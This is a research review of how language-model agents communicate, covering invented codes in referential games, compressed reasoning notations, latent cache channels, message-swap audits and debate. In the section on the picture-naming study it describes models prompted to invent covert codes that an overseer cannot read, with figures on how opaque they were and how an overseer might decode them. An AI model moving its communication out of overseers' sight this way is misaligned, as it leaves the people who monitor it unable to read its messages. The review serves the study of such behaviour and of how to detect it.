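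Zhang and colleagues did train language models together, with one model controlling every player on the good side. Its win rate in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10 per cent to at least 95 per cent. It then won between 72 and 96 per cent of games against nine models it had not trained against. Raters scored the games played after training higher for strategy. Their score for how human the play seemed rose from 1.64 to 2.00 out of 5, but this increase was not statistically significant. The paper describes the raters as people, yet it refers to an overlap between "the scalable evaluator" and one of the opponent models, so a language model may have supplied many of the scores.

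Playing against new opponents is a poor test for drift in this game. If the good players had learned to recognise one another by a habit of phrasing, an unfamiliar werewolf would not know the habit either, and the team would still win. The model's guesses about roles were only moderately accurate, which is evidence against a fully reliable signal, but the players could still have had a partly reliable one. Replacing one of the good players with a model not trained with the others, like the frozen crewmate that Sarkar and colleagues used, would show how much the team depends on a private convention.

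## Trials that compare invented codes with English

Language models that write good English can also invent a code when prompted, so researchers can test the same model on the same task with English and with a code, without further training. If the code does better, it may be because it is shorter. A scout that sends "2" instead of "The target is in room 2" saves five words and conveys the same thing. The code may also draw distinctions that fit the task, for example with a single word for "a noise that could be an echo". Or it may rely on the agents' shared history, as when "same again" sends the hunter back to the last room it visited.

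If length is all that matters, clipped English should do as well as the code. If the code's distinctions matter, a newcomer who gets a dictionary should benefit from them too. And if the meaning comes from shared history, an outsider who sees only the current message won't understand it.

### Naming one picture out of ten

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 that accept images and text: GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-72B, Pixtral-12B and Llama 4 Maverick. A sender and a receiver saw the same ten pictures in different orders. The sender described one picture and the receiver had to pick it out, with a 10 per cent chance of being right by random guessing. The pictures were flags, everyday photographs or computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. A third model, the overseer,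 saw the pictures and the message but interpreted the message as ordinary language.

With the natural prompt, the sender had to describe the target freely, sometimes within a word limit. With the efficient prompt, it first had to invent a concise language for the ten pictures and then use it. With the covert prompt, it had to invent a language that the receiver could follow but an uninformed overseer could not. For both invented languages, the receiver either got the sender's dictionary or made its own from the same pictures. The table gives the share of correct choices when GPT-4o played every role.

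| Message | Reader | Flags | Photographs | Drawn scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, one word | Receiver | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| English, up to 5 words | Receiver | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| English, up to 100 words | Receiver | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Covert code | Receiver with the sender's dictionary | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Covert code | Receiver with its own dictionary | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
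| Covert code | Overseer | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The efficient code beat English of the same length on flags and photographs. With descriptions of about ten characters, for instance, the code scored 0.89 on flags and English scored 0.79. Receivers that didn't know about the code scored 0.10 to 0.15 lower on flags and 0.30 to 0.40 lower on the drawn scenes.

Comparing message lengths makes the code look more efficient than it is, because message length leaves out the dictionary. GPT-4o's efficient dictionaries had 10.6 entries on average for ten pictures, or roughly one name per picture. Any ten distinct labels, including the digits 0 to 9, would have worked as well. In one example, the sender defined "Rondak" as a red background with a black-outlined circle, gave the receiver that definition along with nine others, and then sent only the word "Rondak". The receiver already had most of the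 description in English. Each round also used a new set of pictures, so the agents could not make up for the length of a dictionary by reusing it over many messages.

Most of the vocabulary also came from English. The models joined words ("Snowswoop", "starbord") or mixed new words with English ones, as in "Florvase on dining table". A few definitions used other invented words. GPT-4o defined a "zorp" as a matt cylinder and a "plok" as a small cube, then defined "snarp" as a zorp and a plok close together. This is a small step towards a vocabulary of its own, though every definition still relied on English.

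New words are not a sign that a code is working, either. When the natural prompt allowed only one word, GPT-4o invented words such as "Laptopcat" and "Varok" without being told to, and 46 per cent of its words for flags were new. Pixtral invented even more, at 75 per cent, but its receiver chose correctly 9 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Qwen invented no words and scored 0.70. Carmeli and colleagues suspect that a fault in the set-up may have hurt Pixtral's performance.

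#### How opaque the covert codes were

Fifteen people read GPT-4o's messages about made-up flags without a dictionary and chose correctly 85 per cent of the time with natural messages (plain English), 43 per cent with efficient ones and 31 per cent with covert ones. GPT-4o, also without a dictionary, scored 97, 71 and 53 per cent on the same three types. Carmeli and colleagues conclude that models can develop language variants that they understand better than people do. But GPT-4o also led people by 12 points on natural messages, so about half of its 22-point lead on covert messages may reflect skill at the game. The four models averaged 33 per cent on covert messages, almost the same as people.

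Even the people did three times as well as chance. The covert codes had more parts than the efficient ones. Each had 15 to 23 dictionary entries, depending on the model, and rules for combining them. Many of the entries were shortened English words. Llama 4 Maverick described a person hitting a baseball outdoors as "Hum-Neb-Act-Hit-Out-Vel-Kri", where "Hum" stood for human and "Out" for outdoors. The colour words were arbitrary, such as "Neb" for green. A reader who recognises some of the entries can often rule out most of the ten pictures.

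More surprisingly, a receiver could often read a covert code using a dictionary it had made up itself, though this worked mainly between copies of the same model. When GPT-4o sent messages about photographs, a GPT-4o receiver with its own dictionary scored 0.60, while Qwen and Pixtral receivers each scored 0.15.

In one printed example, a Qwen sender and a Qwen receiver each invented a private language without contact. Both chose "zor" for blue, "fep" for yellow, "kiv" for orange, "mak" for green and "dax" for red, and the rest of their vocabularies matched too. The sender then wrote "dia fep qua mak qua" for a flag divided diagonally into yellow and green, and the receiver found the flag by looking up each word in its own list. The agents had the same weights, the same pictures and nearly the same instructions, so they produced nearly the same dictionary.

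In the table, the overseer and the receiver with its own dictionary are the same model reading the same messages, but the receiver knew there was a code and had built one. An overseer that suspected a code could ask a copy of the sender to invent one, and would then probably do about as well as that receiver. For two Qwen agents on flags, this would raise its score from 0.26 to about 0.59.

Carmeli and colleagues also tried to get the codes to improve with use. They had senders merge old dictionaries with new ones, or refine a dictionary while the ten pictures stayed the same. Accuracy did not rise in either case, and they concluded that improvement probably needs training.

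### Shorter notes for reasoning

*When LLMs Develop Languages* (Pei, Huang and Wang, 2026), presented at the ICML conference, describes CLSR, the system with the clearest savings in length. CLSR replaces the long English reasoning that a model writes before answering with compact notations that models invent. Length is measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

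The notations come from a process of selection:

1. The researchers show a model worked examples and ask it to invent a symbolic language that uses as few tokens as possible without losing the ability to reason. Repeating this gives about a hundred notations.
2. Each notation goes on a text "card" of 500 to 2,000 tokens, which lists its symbols, grammar and rules, with a record of how well it has worked.
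3. The model solves new problems with each notation. The researchers keep the solutions that are correct and short.
4. The model sees those solutions together with the cards that produced them, and writes improved cards. The best old cards survive unchanged.
5. After several generations, a router, which is the same model with a different prompt, chooses notations for each new problem. It can use one, put several to a vote, or run several rounds in which later answers build on earlier ones.

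The table compares CLSR with ordinary written reasoning and with Sketch-of-Thought, a hand-designed style of terse notes. Each cell gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy, then the average number of tokens it generated.

| Problems | Ordinary reasoning | Terse notes | CLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 90.9%, 243 | 90.3%, 107 | 91.2%, 89 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 87.2%, 878 | 81.3%, 294 | 86.8%, 257 |
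| Harder competition maths (AIME) | 46.1%, 4,234 | 38.0%, 2,637 | 43.7%, 2,361 |
| Expert science (GPQA) | 49.1%, 1,085 | 45.2%, 228 | 47.7%, 228 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 66.4%, 134 | 65.8%, 63 | 66.4%, 48 |

Pei and colleagues summarise the saving as three to six times fewer tokens. Their main results cover four models on seven sets of problems. Across these 28 cases, the saving ranges from a factor of 1.6 to 5.0 and is at least three in 12 of them. It is usually smallest on the hardest maths. Accuracy mostly stays within a point or two of ordinary reasoning, with a few losses of three to four points.

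Most of the token saving comes from brevity. On MATH-500, terse notes cut 584 tokens and CLSR cut 621. The invented notations add accuracy at that length, 5.5 points in this case. In a separate single-round comparison, CLSR scored 86.2 per cent with 134 tokens, so its advantage over terse notes doesn't come from the extra rounds.

The difference could still come from something other than the notation. The selection process draws on hundreds of solved problems, and a card of up to 2,000 tokens has room for advice on how to solve them. Terse notes had no comparable help. A fair control would translate the cards into plain English, keep any advice, and ask for short answers, but none of the ablations did this.

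The token counts also leave out the cards, as the picture game left out the dictionaries. The omission matters less here because the cards are reused for many problems and a model reads much faster than it writes. In Pei and colleagues' timings, lengthening the prompt from 512 to 2,048 tokens delayed the first word of the answer by about 0.2 seconds, roughly the time it takes to write 17 tokens.

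#### Whose notation fits which model

If a notation suits the model that invented it, another model should do worse with it. Pei and colleagues tested this by swapping cards between two sizes of Qwen3. Each cell again gives accuracy and the number of tokens.

| Model solving the problems | Model that invented the notation | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 90.3%, 93 | 83.2%, 273 | 45.1%, 329 |
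| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 90.1%, 86 | 82.6%, 195 | 43.5%, 254 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 91.2%, 89 | 86.8%, 257 | 47.7%, 228 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 89.2%, 84 | 81.8%, 183 | 42.1%, 172 |

Every exchange of notations lowered accuracy. On all three sets of problems, the larger model did worse with the smaller model's notations than the smaller model did, so the notations worked better for the model that invented them. Pei and colleagues call this a dialect mismatch. However, the borrowed notations also led each model to write less, by nearly half in the comparison between the two models on GPQA (172 tokens against 329), and a model that writes less reasoning may get more answers wrong in any language. Notations can evidently work across model families, since in another test Llama 3.1 70B used notations invented by Qwen3-8B and roughly matched the accuracy of its ordinary reasoning with about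 a third of the tokens.

Even if a model clearly performed worse with a borrowed notation, that would be little evidence of how it thinks. People who learned arithmetic with Arabic numerals are slow with Roman ones, which shows that the familiar notation is a better tool for them, not that their thoughts consist of Arabic numerals.

Pei and colleagues describe the notations as machine-oriented languages that draw on mathematical notation, abbreviations and other conventions the model learned from people. They do not claim that the notations arose independently of human language. The solutions can fairly be described as compressed English and maths, since they keep variable names, short operators and markers for subgoals and checks but drop the connecting prose.

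#### Why this is not a test of belief

CLSR's agents all see the same question. No agent knows something that another needs to find out, so the notation works more like a set of working notes than like the scout's report. This also limits the use of a theorem in the paper, which gives a minimum for the expected number of tokens:

E[tokens] ≥ [H(Y | x) − h(δ) − δ log₂(n − 1)] / κ.

Y is the correct answer to question x, n is the number of possible answers, δ is the permitted error rate, h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ, and κ is the most information, in bits, that one token can reveal about the answer.

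The formula suits the hunter's task. With four equally likely rooms and a permitted error rate of 15 per cent, the numerator is 2 − 0.61 − 0.24 = 1.15 bits. The scout's four-symbol code, which left the hunter right in 85 per cent of rounds, conveyed exactly that much about the room. But a maths problem has one correct answer, so once the question is fixed, no uncertainty about Y remains and the required information is zero. The bound therefore can't be used to work out how many tokens a solution needs, because those tokens serve to carry out a calculation rather than to tell someone a fact.

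### Codes that grow over many rounds

A code can also develop through repeated play, as it does between agents trained from scratch. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the model gpt-5.4-mini play a referential game for 200 rounds with no training. The eight objects in the game were each red or blue, round or square, and small or large. Four appeared in each round, and the sender could send only a short string of letters such as "A B A". After each round, both agents saw which object was the target and whether the receiver had picked it.

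Since the models' weights never changed, a convention could persist only through the agents' memory. All the agents saw their most recent 20 rounds, and most had some further form of memory. The table shows accuracy in the final 50 rounds with a three-letter alphabet and messages three letters long, which allows 27 different messages. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Memory beyond the last 20 rounds | Accuracy |
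|---|---|
| Public table of which messages had worked | 0.83 |
| None | 0.66 |
| Private notebook, rewritten every round | 0.65 |
| Private list with ten slots | 0.53 |
| The same list with a general note | 0.46 |

These are averages of three runs, and some conditions varied a lot between runs. In further runs with different numbers of letters and message lengths, the notebook was the most reliable private memory, and it reached 0.87 with 25 possible messages. Having more possible messages than objects generally helped. Agents without a notebook did best with a moderate number of messages and got worse when there were many, because 20 rounds of history no longer covered the code. The slot lists filled up with old entries that contradicted each other. The general note was supposed to hold insights about the code as a whole, but by round 30 it had stopped changing and only repeated what the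 prompt already said.

Talebirad and colleagues exclude the public table from their analysis of structure because, they argue, agents who look meanings up don't need to form a convention. By Lewis's standard, these agents did form one, since the table recorded only their own successes and another pair could have filled it in differently. But the parts of a message in their code had no relation to the features of an object.

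The accuracy figures make these codes look better than they are, because the receiver chooses among only four objects. If a sender never mentions size, every object shares its message with one other. That other object is among the remaining candidates in three rounds out of seven, and the receiver then guesses between the two, so it is right 79 per cent of the time overall. If the sender mentions only colour, the receiver is right 49 per cent of the time, close to what agents with the slot list achieved. In the condition with no added memory, three-quarters of the objects did share their usual message with another object, and the receiver relied on the set of four candidates to work out which was meant.

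The study had no English condition, but English would almost certainly have been more accurate. A phrase like "small red circle" identifies any of these objects from the first round, while the models using invented codes still made mistakes after 150 rounds. Two capable models that are not allowed to use words lose accuracy while they work out a replacement.

#### From a sentence to five characters

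Agents can abandon English even when it works well for them. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for observing this. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes the platform's main scenario, in which a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill. A stranger who can see the symptoms but knows no Veyru medicine talks by phone to a doctor who does. The Veyru gets worse the longer they take to communicate.

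The agents began in plain English, and nobody told them to encode or hide their messages. The messages got shorter over repeated rounds. In an example from the news report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), an instruction that started as a full English sentence ended as "@D8fB", which the other agent understood and acted on.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that three things were essential: pressure to be efficient, a strong enough model, and a "postmortem" between rounds in which the agents could agree on conventions. The postmortem may explain why GlossoGen's codes developed but the attempts to improve dictionaries in the picture game failed, because the senders in that game revised their codes alone and learned only whether the last guess had been right.

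New agents could learn an existing code just by seeing it used, and so could weaker models that were unable to invent one. This is evidence that understanding a code doesn't require sharing its inventors' history. That history explains why "@D8fB" means what it does, but an observer who sees enough uses can work out the meaning. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that the codes are incomprehensible to people. That is certainly true of a person who sees one message, but someone who followed the rounds from the beginning, including the postmortems, would have a much better chance of understanding them.

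It is harder to tell whether these codes are new languages than it was for the picture game or CLSR. The researchers describe them as compositional and morphologically productive, meaning that agents build messages from meaningful parts and can form new words from them, which an abbreviation of one fixed sentence can't do. But the agents started from English, and a set of short codes for symptoms and treatments could still divide the world into the same categories as English. A firmer test would be whether the code develops words for combinations that English needs a phrase to express, and whether those words help newcomers more than terse English would.

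### Labels with nothing to describe

The role of shared history is easiest to see when an English description can't distinguish one object from another. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026) reports follow-up experiments in which agents received objects with no distinguishing features. The agents still introduced labels for them, and separate populations settled on different labels. Such labels can't be compressed descriptions. Like Lewis's arbitrary symbols, they get their meaning only from the record of which agents used which name for which object.

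The users of a language also shape it over time. Kouwenhoven and others studied this by having language models learn and use artificial languages in referential games. The languages were holistic at first, meaning that each signal named a whole object and the parts of the signal had no meaning. According to Talebirad and colleagues, the languages acquired compositional structure as one generation of agents passed them to the next. They also became easier to learn. But some vocabularies degenerated in a way that human languages don't, with one word covering too many things. A language with very few words is easy to learn, so the pressure to be learnable has to be balanced by pressure to tell objects apart.

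In a second set of trials, in 2025, people played with people, models with models, and people with models. All three pairings developed vocabularies that referred reliably to the objects. The languages that models developed among themselves were less varied and more degenerate, while those of mixed pairs were closer to human ones. Models evidently adapt to a human partner's preferences. This keeps a code readable with less effort than any of the penalties researchers use against drift under reward training, but it requires a human player.

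### What a correct choice leaves open

Most of these trials measure what the receiver learned from a message only by the option it chose. The receiver picks the option it considers most likely, however sure it is, so accuracy can't show whether a code conveys how confident the sender is. The picture-game prompts also gave the sender no reason to be unsure, since it could see the target.

The receiver can also be right for reasons that have little to do with the code. In one picture game, GPT-4o invented "Trianglora" and defined it as "a triangular shape with a sunburst at the top". The receiver had this definition, but its written reasoning mentioned only triangles. It looked for a picture with a prominent triangle and correctly chose the flag of Antigua and Barbuda. It had apparently read the English root of the word and ignored the rest of the definition. In another game, the sender used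 "Redcross" for the Swiss flag, a white cross on red. The receiver used the code's dictionary and chose correctly, while the overseer relied on the English meaning and looked for a red cross. Both of the receiver's answers count equally toward accuracy, although the invented meaning clearly mattered only in the second.

Written reasoning is some help here, but a model's explanation of its choice may not be accurate. Talebirad and colleagues also had their agents record a reason of up to 20 words each round, which the partner never saw. In a sample from round 7, the sender sent "A B A" and noted that it meant the small red circle, although the target was the small blue one. If the receiver chose correctly in that round, it did so from a message that, according to the sender's note, meant a different object.

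## Tests that alter messages between language-model agents

Teams of language models often score higher when their members exchange messages, but the improvement is weak evidence that they used the content of the messages. A model that receives another's work also gets a longer input and often another attempt at the problem, and either can change its answer. Suppose the hunter finds the right room in 60 per cent of rounds on its own and in 70 per cent with the scout's message. The hunter may have used the target's location from the message, or a few extra lines of any text may have changed its reasoning. Giving the hunter a message from another round would help separate these explanations.

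### Four versions of one message

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, July 2026) applies this idea to LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one language model work on a problem in turn. The copies pass on latent messages as a key-value cache, the numbers that a model stores for every token it has processed and uses to produce the next token. The receiver starts with the sender's cache in place, much as if it had processed the sender's text itself.

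The audit replaces the message just before it enters the receiver and keeps the receiver's prompt, weights and settings the same. The receiver works on each problem in four settings:

1. It gets no message.
2. It gets a message that the sender produced about another problem from the same test, of about the same length.
3. It gets a message that it produced itself about the current problem, using the same amount of computation as the sender.
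4. It gets the sender's message about the current problem.

An ordinary benchmark compares only the sender's message with no message. The audit splits that difference in two:

A_current − A_none = (A_other − A_none) + (A_current − A_other),

where A is the receiver's accuracy. The first bracket is the effect of a message with the right format and the wrong content. The second is what relevant content adds. Comparing the sender's message with the self-generated one then shows whether a second agent was needed at all, or whether the receiver could have produced something equally useful alone.

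The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to no message. The self-generated figures follow from the published differences.

| Problems and model | Message about another problem | Self-generated message | Sender's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −6.17 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +8.33 | +8.33 | +15.00 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +8.13 | 0.00 | +10.00 |

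On school arithmetic (GSM8K), a message about another problem lowered the smaller model's score by 6.17 points, and relevant content restored 5.17 of them. An ordinary comparison would show only the net loss of one point, so the channel would appear to have almost no effect. On competition maths (MATH-500), the channel raised the same model's score by 15.00 points. A message about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.33, so only the other 6.67 depended on relevant content.

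On GSM8K, the receiver scored two points higher with a message it generated itself than with the sender's, so useful content did not require a second agent. On MATH-500, the larger model scored eight points lower with its own message about the problem it was solving than with the sender's message about a different problem, which is hard to explain by content.

The length limit may explain why irrelevant messages help on MATH-500. The receivers had 2,048 tokens to write out their reasoning and then answer, and they scored zero if no answer appeared. Any message that led a receiver to write less could therefore raise its score on long problems.

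The samples are small. The MATH-500 results come from a single run on 60 problems for the smaller model and 40 for the larger, so the gain of 15.00 points is a net nine problems and the 6.67 points equal four. The 95 per cent interval on the 6.67 runs from 0.42 to 12.50. For the larger model, relevant content added 1.88 points, with an interval that includes zero. The GSM8K split for the smaller model is better supported, with 100 problems, three runs and intervals that exclude zero for both parts. For the larger model on GSM8K, both parts changed sign, to +3.96 and −2.29. Zhang and Emu also checked whether the effects of relevant content or of a second agent were within one point of zero, which they treated as negligible, but none of the intervals was narrow enough to show this.

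They also adapted causal influence of communication (CIC), a measure Lowe and colleagues had devised for discrete symbols, to test how much the receiver's predictions change when a message from another problem replaces the current one. Large changes in the prediction for the first token did not reliably accompany better answers, and accuracy still improved in some runs where the changes were small.

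The audit included only latent messages and had no condition in which the sender wrote in English, so its results can't be used to rank latent messages against language-like ones.

### When the receiver needs what the sender knows

On these benchmarks, both agents see the same problem, so the receiver can do well without learning anything from the sender. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) built a task closer to the scout and hunter's. The sender sees four facts, each linking a made-up name to a made-up word. The receiver sees only a question asking which name goes with a certain word.

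The receiver, Qwen3-8B, answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs when it was given the sender's cache. With a cache that held four irrelevant facts, it was right 23 to 25 per cent of the time, which is about chance. With a cache from another question, its accuracy fell below chance, to 11 per cent, because it relied on the misleading cache and chose the option that was correct for the other question in about 64 per cent of cases.

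Cheng and colleagues then repeated the wrong-problem test on standard benchmarks, with 500 problems and five runs. On GSM8K, relevant content added 1.52 points for Qwen3-4B and nothing for Qwen3-8B. The smaller audit had estimated 5.17 and −2.29 points, respectively. For all three Qwen3 sizes tested, they could rule out an effect larger than 2.8 points, the average gain over text that LatentMAS's developers had reported.

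On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with a cache from another question lowered the score by 0.4. Without the second comparison, a researcher might have attributed the whole 14.7-point drop to communication. Lowe and colleagues had warned of the same problem with blank messages.

A channel can fail to deliver the sender's private knowledge. The same test of invented facts gave much weaker results for two other systems. KVComm, which passes on only some layers' caches, was right 31 to 33 per cent of the time with the correct message and 22 to 23 per cent with a mismatched one. C2C, which uses a trained network to convert one model's cache for another, was right about 23 per cent of the time with either message. Cheng and colleagues tested each system in only one configuration, and they do not claim that C2C's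 published gains on other tasks are false.

In another condition, the receiver got the facts directly in its prompt and scored nearly perfectly. This checks that the receiver can do the task, but it doesn't compare latent messages with English ones, because no sender had to decide what to write.

*LatBridge* (2026) replaces varying amounts of a latent message, from 10 to 100 per cent, with parts of a message about a similar problem. It too reports that sending a fully mismatched message can give different results from sending no message.

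### Swapping one fact

An experimenter can find out which part of a message matters by changing one fact that the sender sees, letting the sender produce a new message, and checking whether the receiver's answer changes to match.

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues used this design in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (October 2026). Diffusion language models produce an answer by repeatedly revising a partly masked sequence, rather than writing one token after another. In one task, the first agent knows which of ten slots it needs a code for, and the second has a table of codes but doesn't know which slot the first needs. The first sends a latent request, the second returns a latent reply, and the first then gives the code. The researchers changed an entry in the second agent's table and left everything the first agent saw unchanged. With Dream-7B, the first agent answered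 with the substituted code every time.

In a simpler task with a much smaller model, changing the sender's fact changed the receiver's answer in 89.4 per cent of examples, and in 72.9 per cent the receiver gave the substituted answer. In about one example in six, therefore, the answer changed to something else. A test that checked only whether the answer changed would have counted these examples as successes.

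The equivalent for the scout and hunter is to move the target from room 2 to room 4 before the scout looks, while keeping the hunter's surroundings the same. The scout then produces the new message itself, whereas Pitzer and Mihai made theirs by flipping bits.

Gazzaev and colleagues also show why comparing correct messages with wrong ones differs from comparing them with no messages. They split the evidence for science questions between two agents. The receiver was right 80.8 per cent of the time with the correct messages, 72.6 per cent with none and 46.8 per cent with messages about other questions. Accuracy with the correct messages was therefore 34.0 points higher than with the wrong ones, but only 8.2 points higher than with none. The other 25.8 points are the harm done by the wrong messages.

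The researchers trained a separate channel for each task using labelled examples and did not compare these channels with text. Only the design of the test carries over to other systems.

### Edits to written messages

An experimenter can make the same kind of change to an English message by editing its words. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model draft an answer and a second model give the final one. The second model also had its own evidence, such as relevant passages or the layout of a database. They kept this evidence fixed and either hid the draft from the second model, showed it unchanged, or showed it with its conclusion reversed.

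Five receiving models, tested on five sets of questions, could answer 2,667 questions correctly from their own evidence. After seeing the draft, they got 297 of these wrong, or 11 per cent. In the worst combination of model and question set, the figure was 32 per cent. Of the 82 new errors the researchers examined, 77 matched the wrong answer in the draft.

When GPT-4o-mini answered database questions a second time, it lost 17 correct answers if it saw a draft and 2 if it did not, so the extra attempt does not explain the harm from seeing a draft. Deference to a teammate does not explain it either, because calling the draft "unverified tool output" made no detectable difference on one set of questions. Having the receiver answer on its own before it saw the draft did not help.

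Gong and colleagues then reversed the conclusions of drafts while keeping their citations and step-by-step layout. In all 11 combinations they tested, making a correct conclusion wrong lowered accuracy and making a wrong one correct raised it. These edits were fairly large, since the two versions shared only 60 to 73 per cent of their tokens. When the researchers changed just the answer line and one sentence stating the conclusion, the effect was significant in four of nine combinations. The stated conclusion can therefore influence a receiver on its own, but the reasoning around it adds to the effect.

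The receiver's answer moved in the direction an English speaker would predict from the edit. This is much better evidence than a high team score that the meaning of English text causes a decision.

It doesn't follow that a receiver is at fault whenever it gives up a correct answer. Suppose the hunter's own evidence gives room 2 a probability of 0.7 and the other rooms 0.1 each, and the scout, whose evidence is independent, is right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise equally likely to name any wrong room. If the scout says "room 3", Bayes' rule gives room 3 a probability of

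(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.033 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.033) = 0.75.

The hunter should go to room 3, although that choice will be wrong in a quarter of such rounds. A better test is whether messages help on balance. Gong and colleagues found that when receivers had their own evidence, the help and harm from messages nearly cancelled out, so the average again hid both effects. Removing the drafts does not solve the problem, because removing correct ones lowered scores by 21 to 25 points.

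*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tests a text counterpart to the audit's self-generated messages. Teams of ten copies of a small model revised their answers either after reading one another's reasoning or alone. Debate never did better than revising alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The copies all had the same problem and no private facts, so reading one another's reasoning could add little that a second attempt could not.

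*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) controls for the timing and length of messages. Some agents receive the real message only after they have committed to an action. The message can't have caused that action, so any match between the two must have another explanation. Other agents receive neutral text with the same number of words, which separates the effect of a message's content from that of its length.

#### Errors and insights in a network

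An edit can also show how far one message travels. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, connected six GPT-3.5 agents in networks ranging from a chain to one in which every pair was linked. They forced one agent to give a wrong answer to each of 500 exam questions that the team had answered correctly. They then gave one agent the right answer to each of 500 questions that the team had answered incorrectly.

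For each agent i, CAPE_i is 1 if the change flips the team's final answer between right and wrong, and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a network of N agents is

TCTE = (1/N) Σ_i CAPE_i / √d_i,

where d_i is the number of links agent i has. Errors spread most in the full network, and the score was up to 19 per cent lower in the chain. Correct answers also spread best in the full network, which scored 10.5 per cent higher than the chain. The team was most accurate with a moderate number of links.

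These scores understate how much the links matter. Each flip counts for 1/√5, or 0.45, in the full network, where every agent has five links, and for at least 1/√2, or 0.71, in the chain, where no agent has more than two. Since the full network still scored higher, its answers must have flipped at least 1.6 times as often as the chain's.

CAPE doesn't measure whether the team adopted the error that the researchers planted. Some answers might also flip if the same team ran again. The cases that Gong and colleagues checked are therefore better evidence about content, while Shen and colleagues better show how a network amplifies it.

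#### A changed belief with an unchanged choice

An argument can affect a receiver without changing which option the receiver picks. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 political and social questions. The models held the same option at the end as at the start in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons.

Qian also had two models rate a position they had stated earlier, once after a peer's argument and once after neutral filler of the same length. After a peer pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, although it remained almost certain of its chosen option. The other model, Inkling, rarely changed its rating. A count of changed options would have missed the effect on Qwen3.8-27B, so the rating is the kind of separate measure that Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky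 wanted. Qian cautions that the ratings are responses to the current text and may not reflect lasting beliefs.

The members' messages were a poor guide to their positions. When told to be friendly, they said they strongly agreed with a peer in 71 to 96 per cent of replies, compared with 10 to 19 per cent when told to be hostile. Qian shows that whether a model says "I disagree" can depend heavily on the tone it has been told to adopt, even when its answer stays the same.

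### Cheap talk in repeated games

Agents with partly opposed interests have less reason to believe each other. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself reduce the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested cheap talk on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in 19,200 ten-round matches. Each player chose A or B in every round. In some matches, the players first sent each other a short sentence.

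The main measure was how often a player changed its action from one round to the next. Messages reduced this rate from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent on average. Players also chose A more often, and average rewards rose in all four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where A is the cooperative choice and B always gives the individual a higher reward, the share of A choices rose from 59 to 82 per cent.

Much of the reduction came from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they changed action in more than nine rounds out of ten, mostly by alternating between A and B, even in a game where A always gives the higher payoff. The messages largely ended this. The reductions for the other two models were only 14.5 and 8.3 points.

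To find out what in the messages mattered, the researchers replayed recorded matches and changed only the text just before each choice. For each version they calculated the probability that two successive choices would differ. If the model chooses A with probability p in one round and p′ in the next, that probability is

(p′ − p)² + p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′).

The first term measures how much the model's preference changes between rounds, and the other two measure how uncertain its choice is within each round. If the preference falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the switching probability is 0.82, of which 0.64 comes from the change. If the preference stays at 0.5, the switching probability is 0.5, all from uncertainty.

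The table shows by how many percentage points each text reduced this probability, compared with no text. A negative number means the text made switching more likely.

| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.94 | 4.40 | −0.43 | −0.75 |
| Player's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.13 | 5.37 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated facts | 7.39 | 4.82 | −0.63 | 2.42 |
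| Unrelated facts, labelled as the partner's | −8.19 | −0.52 | −6.38 | −10.92 |

The unrelated text, beginning "The sky is blue. Grass is green", had more than half the effect of a real message on Qwen and slightly more effect than a real message on Falcon. Nearly all of its effect on Qwen came from making the model more confident in its choice within a round. Content also mattered to Qwen, because the same facts made it less stable when they appeared to come from the partner. But Qwen's own message, relabelled as the partner's, worked as well as the partner's actual message. Qwen was apparently responding to the kind of thing a partner might say, rather than to information about this particular partner.

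The latest message made almost no difference to whether Granite switched, although messages cut its switching by 73.5 points over whole matches. That reduction must have come from something else, such as earlier messages or writing its own messages. Lorè and colleagues also found that a sentence's effect depends on what has just happened. Compared with a statement about mutual benefit, a partner's statement that it would put its own score first made Gemma more likely to switch if the partner had just played A and less likely if the partner had just played B.

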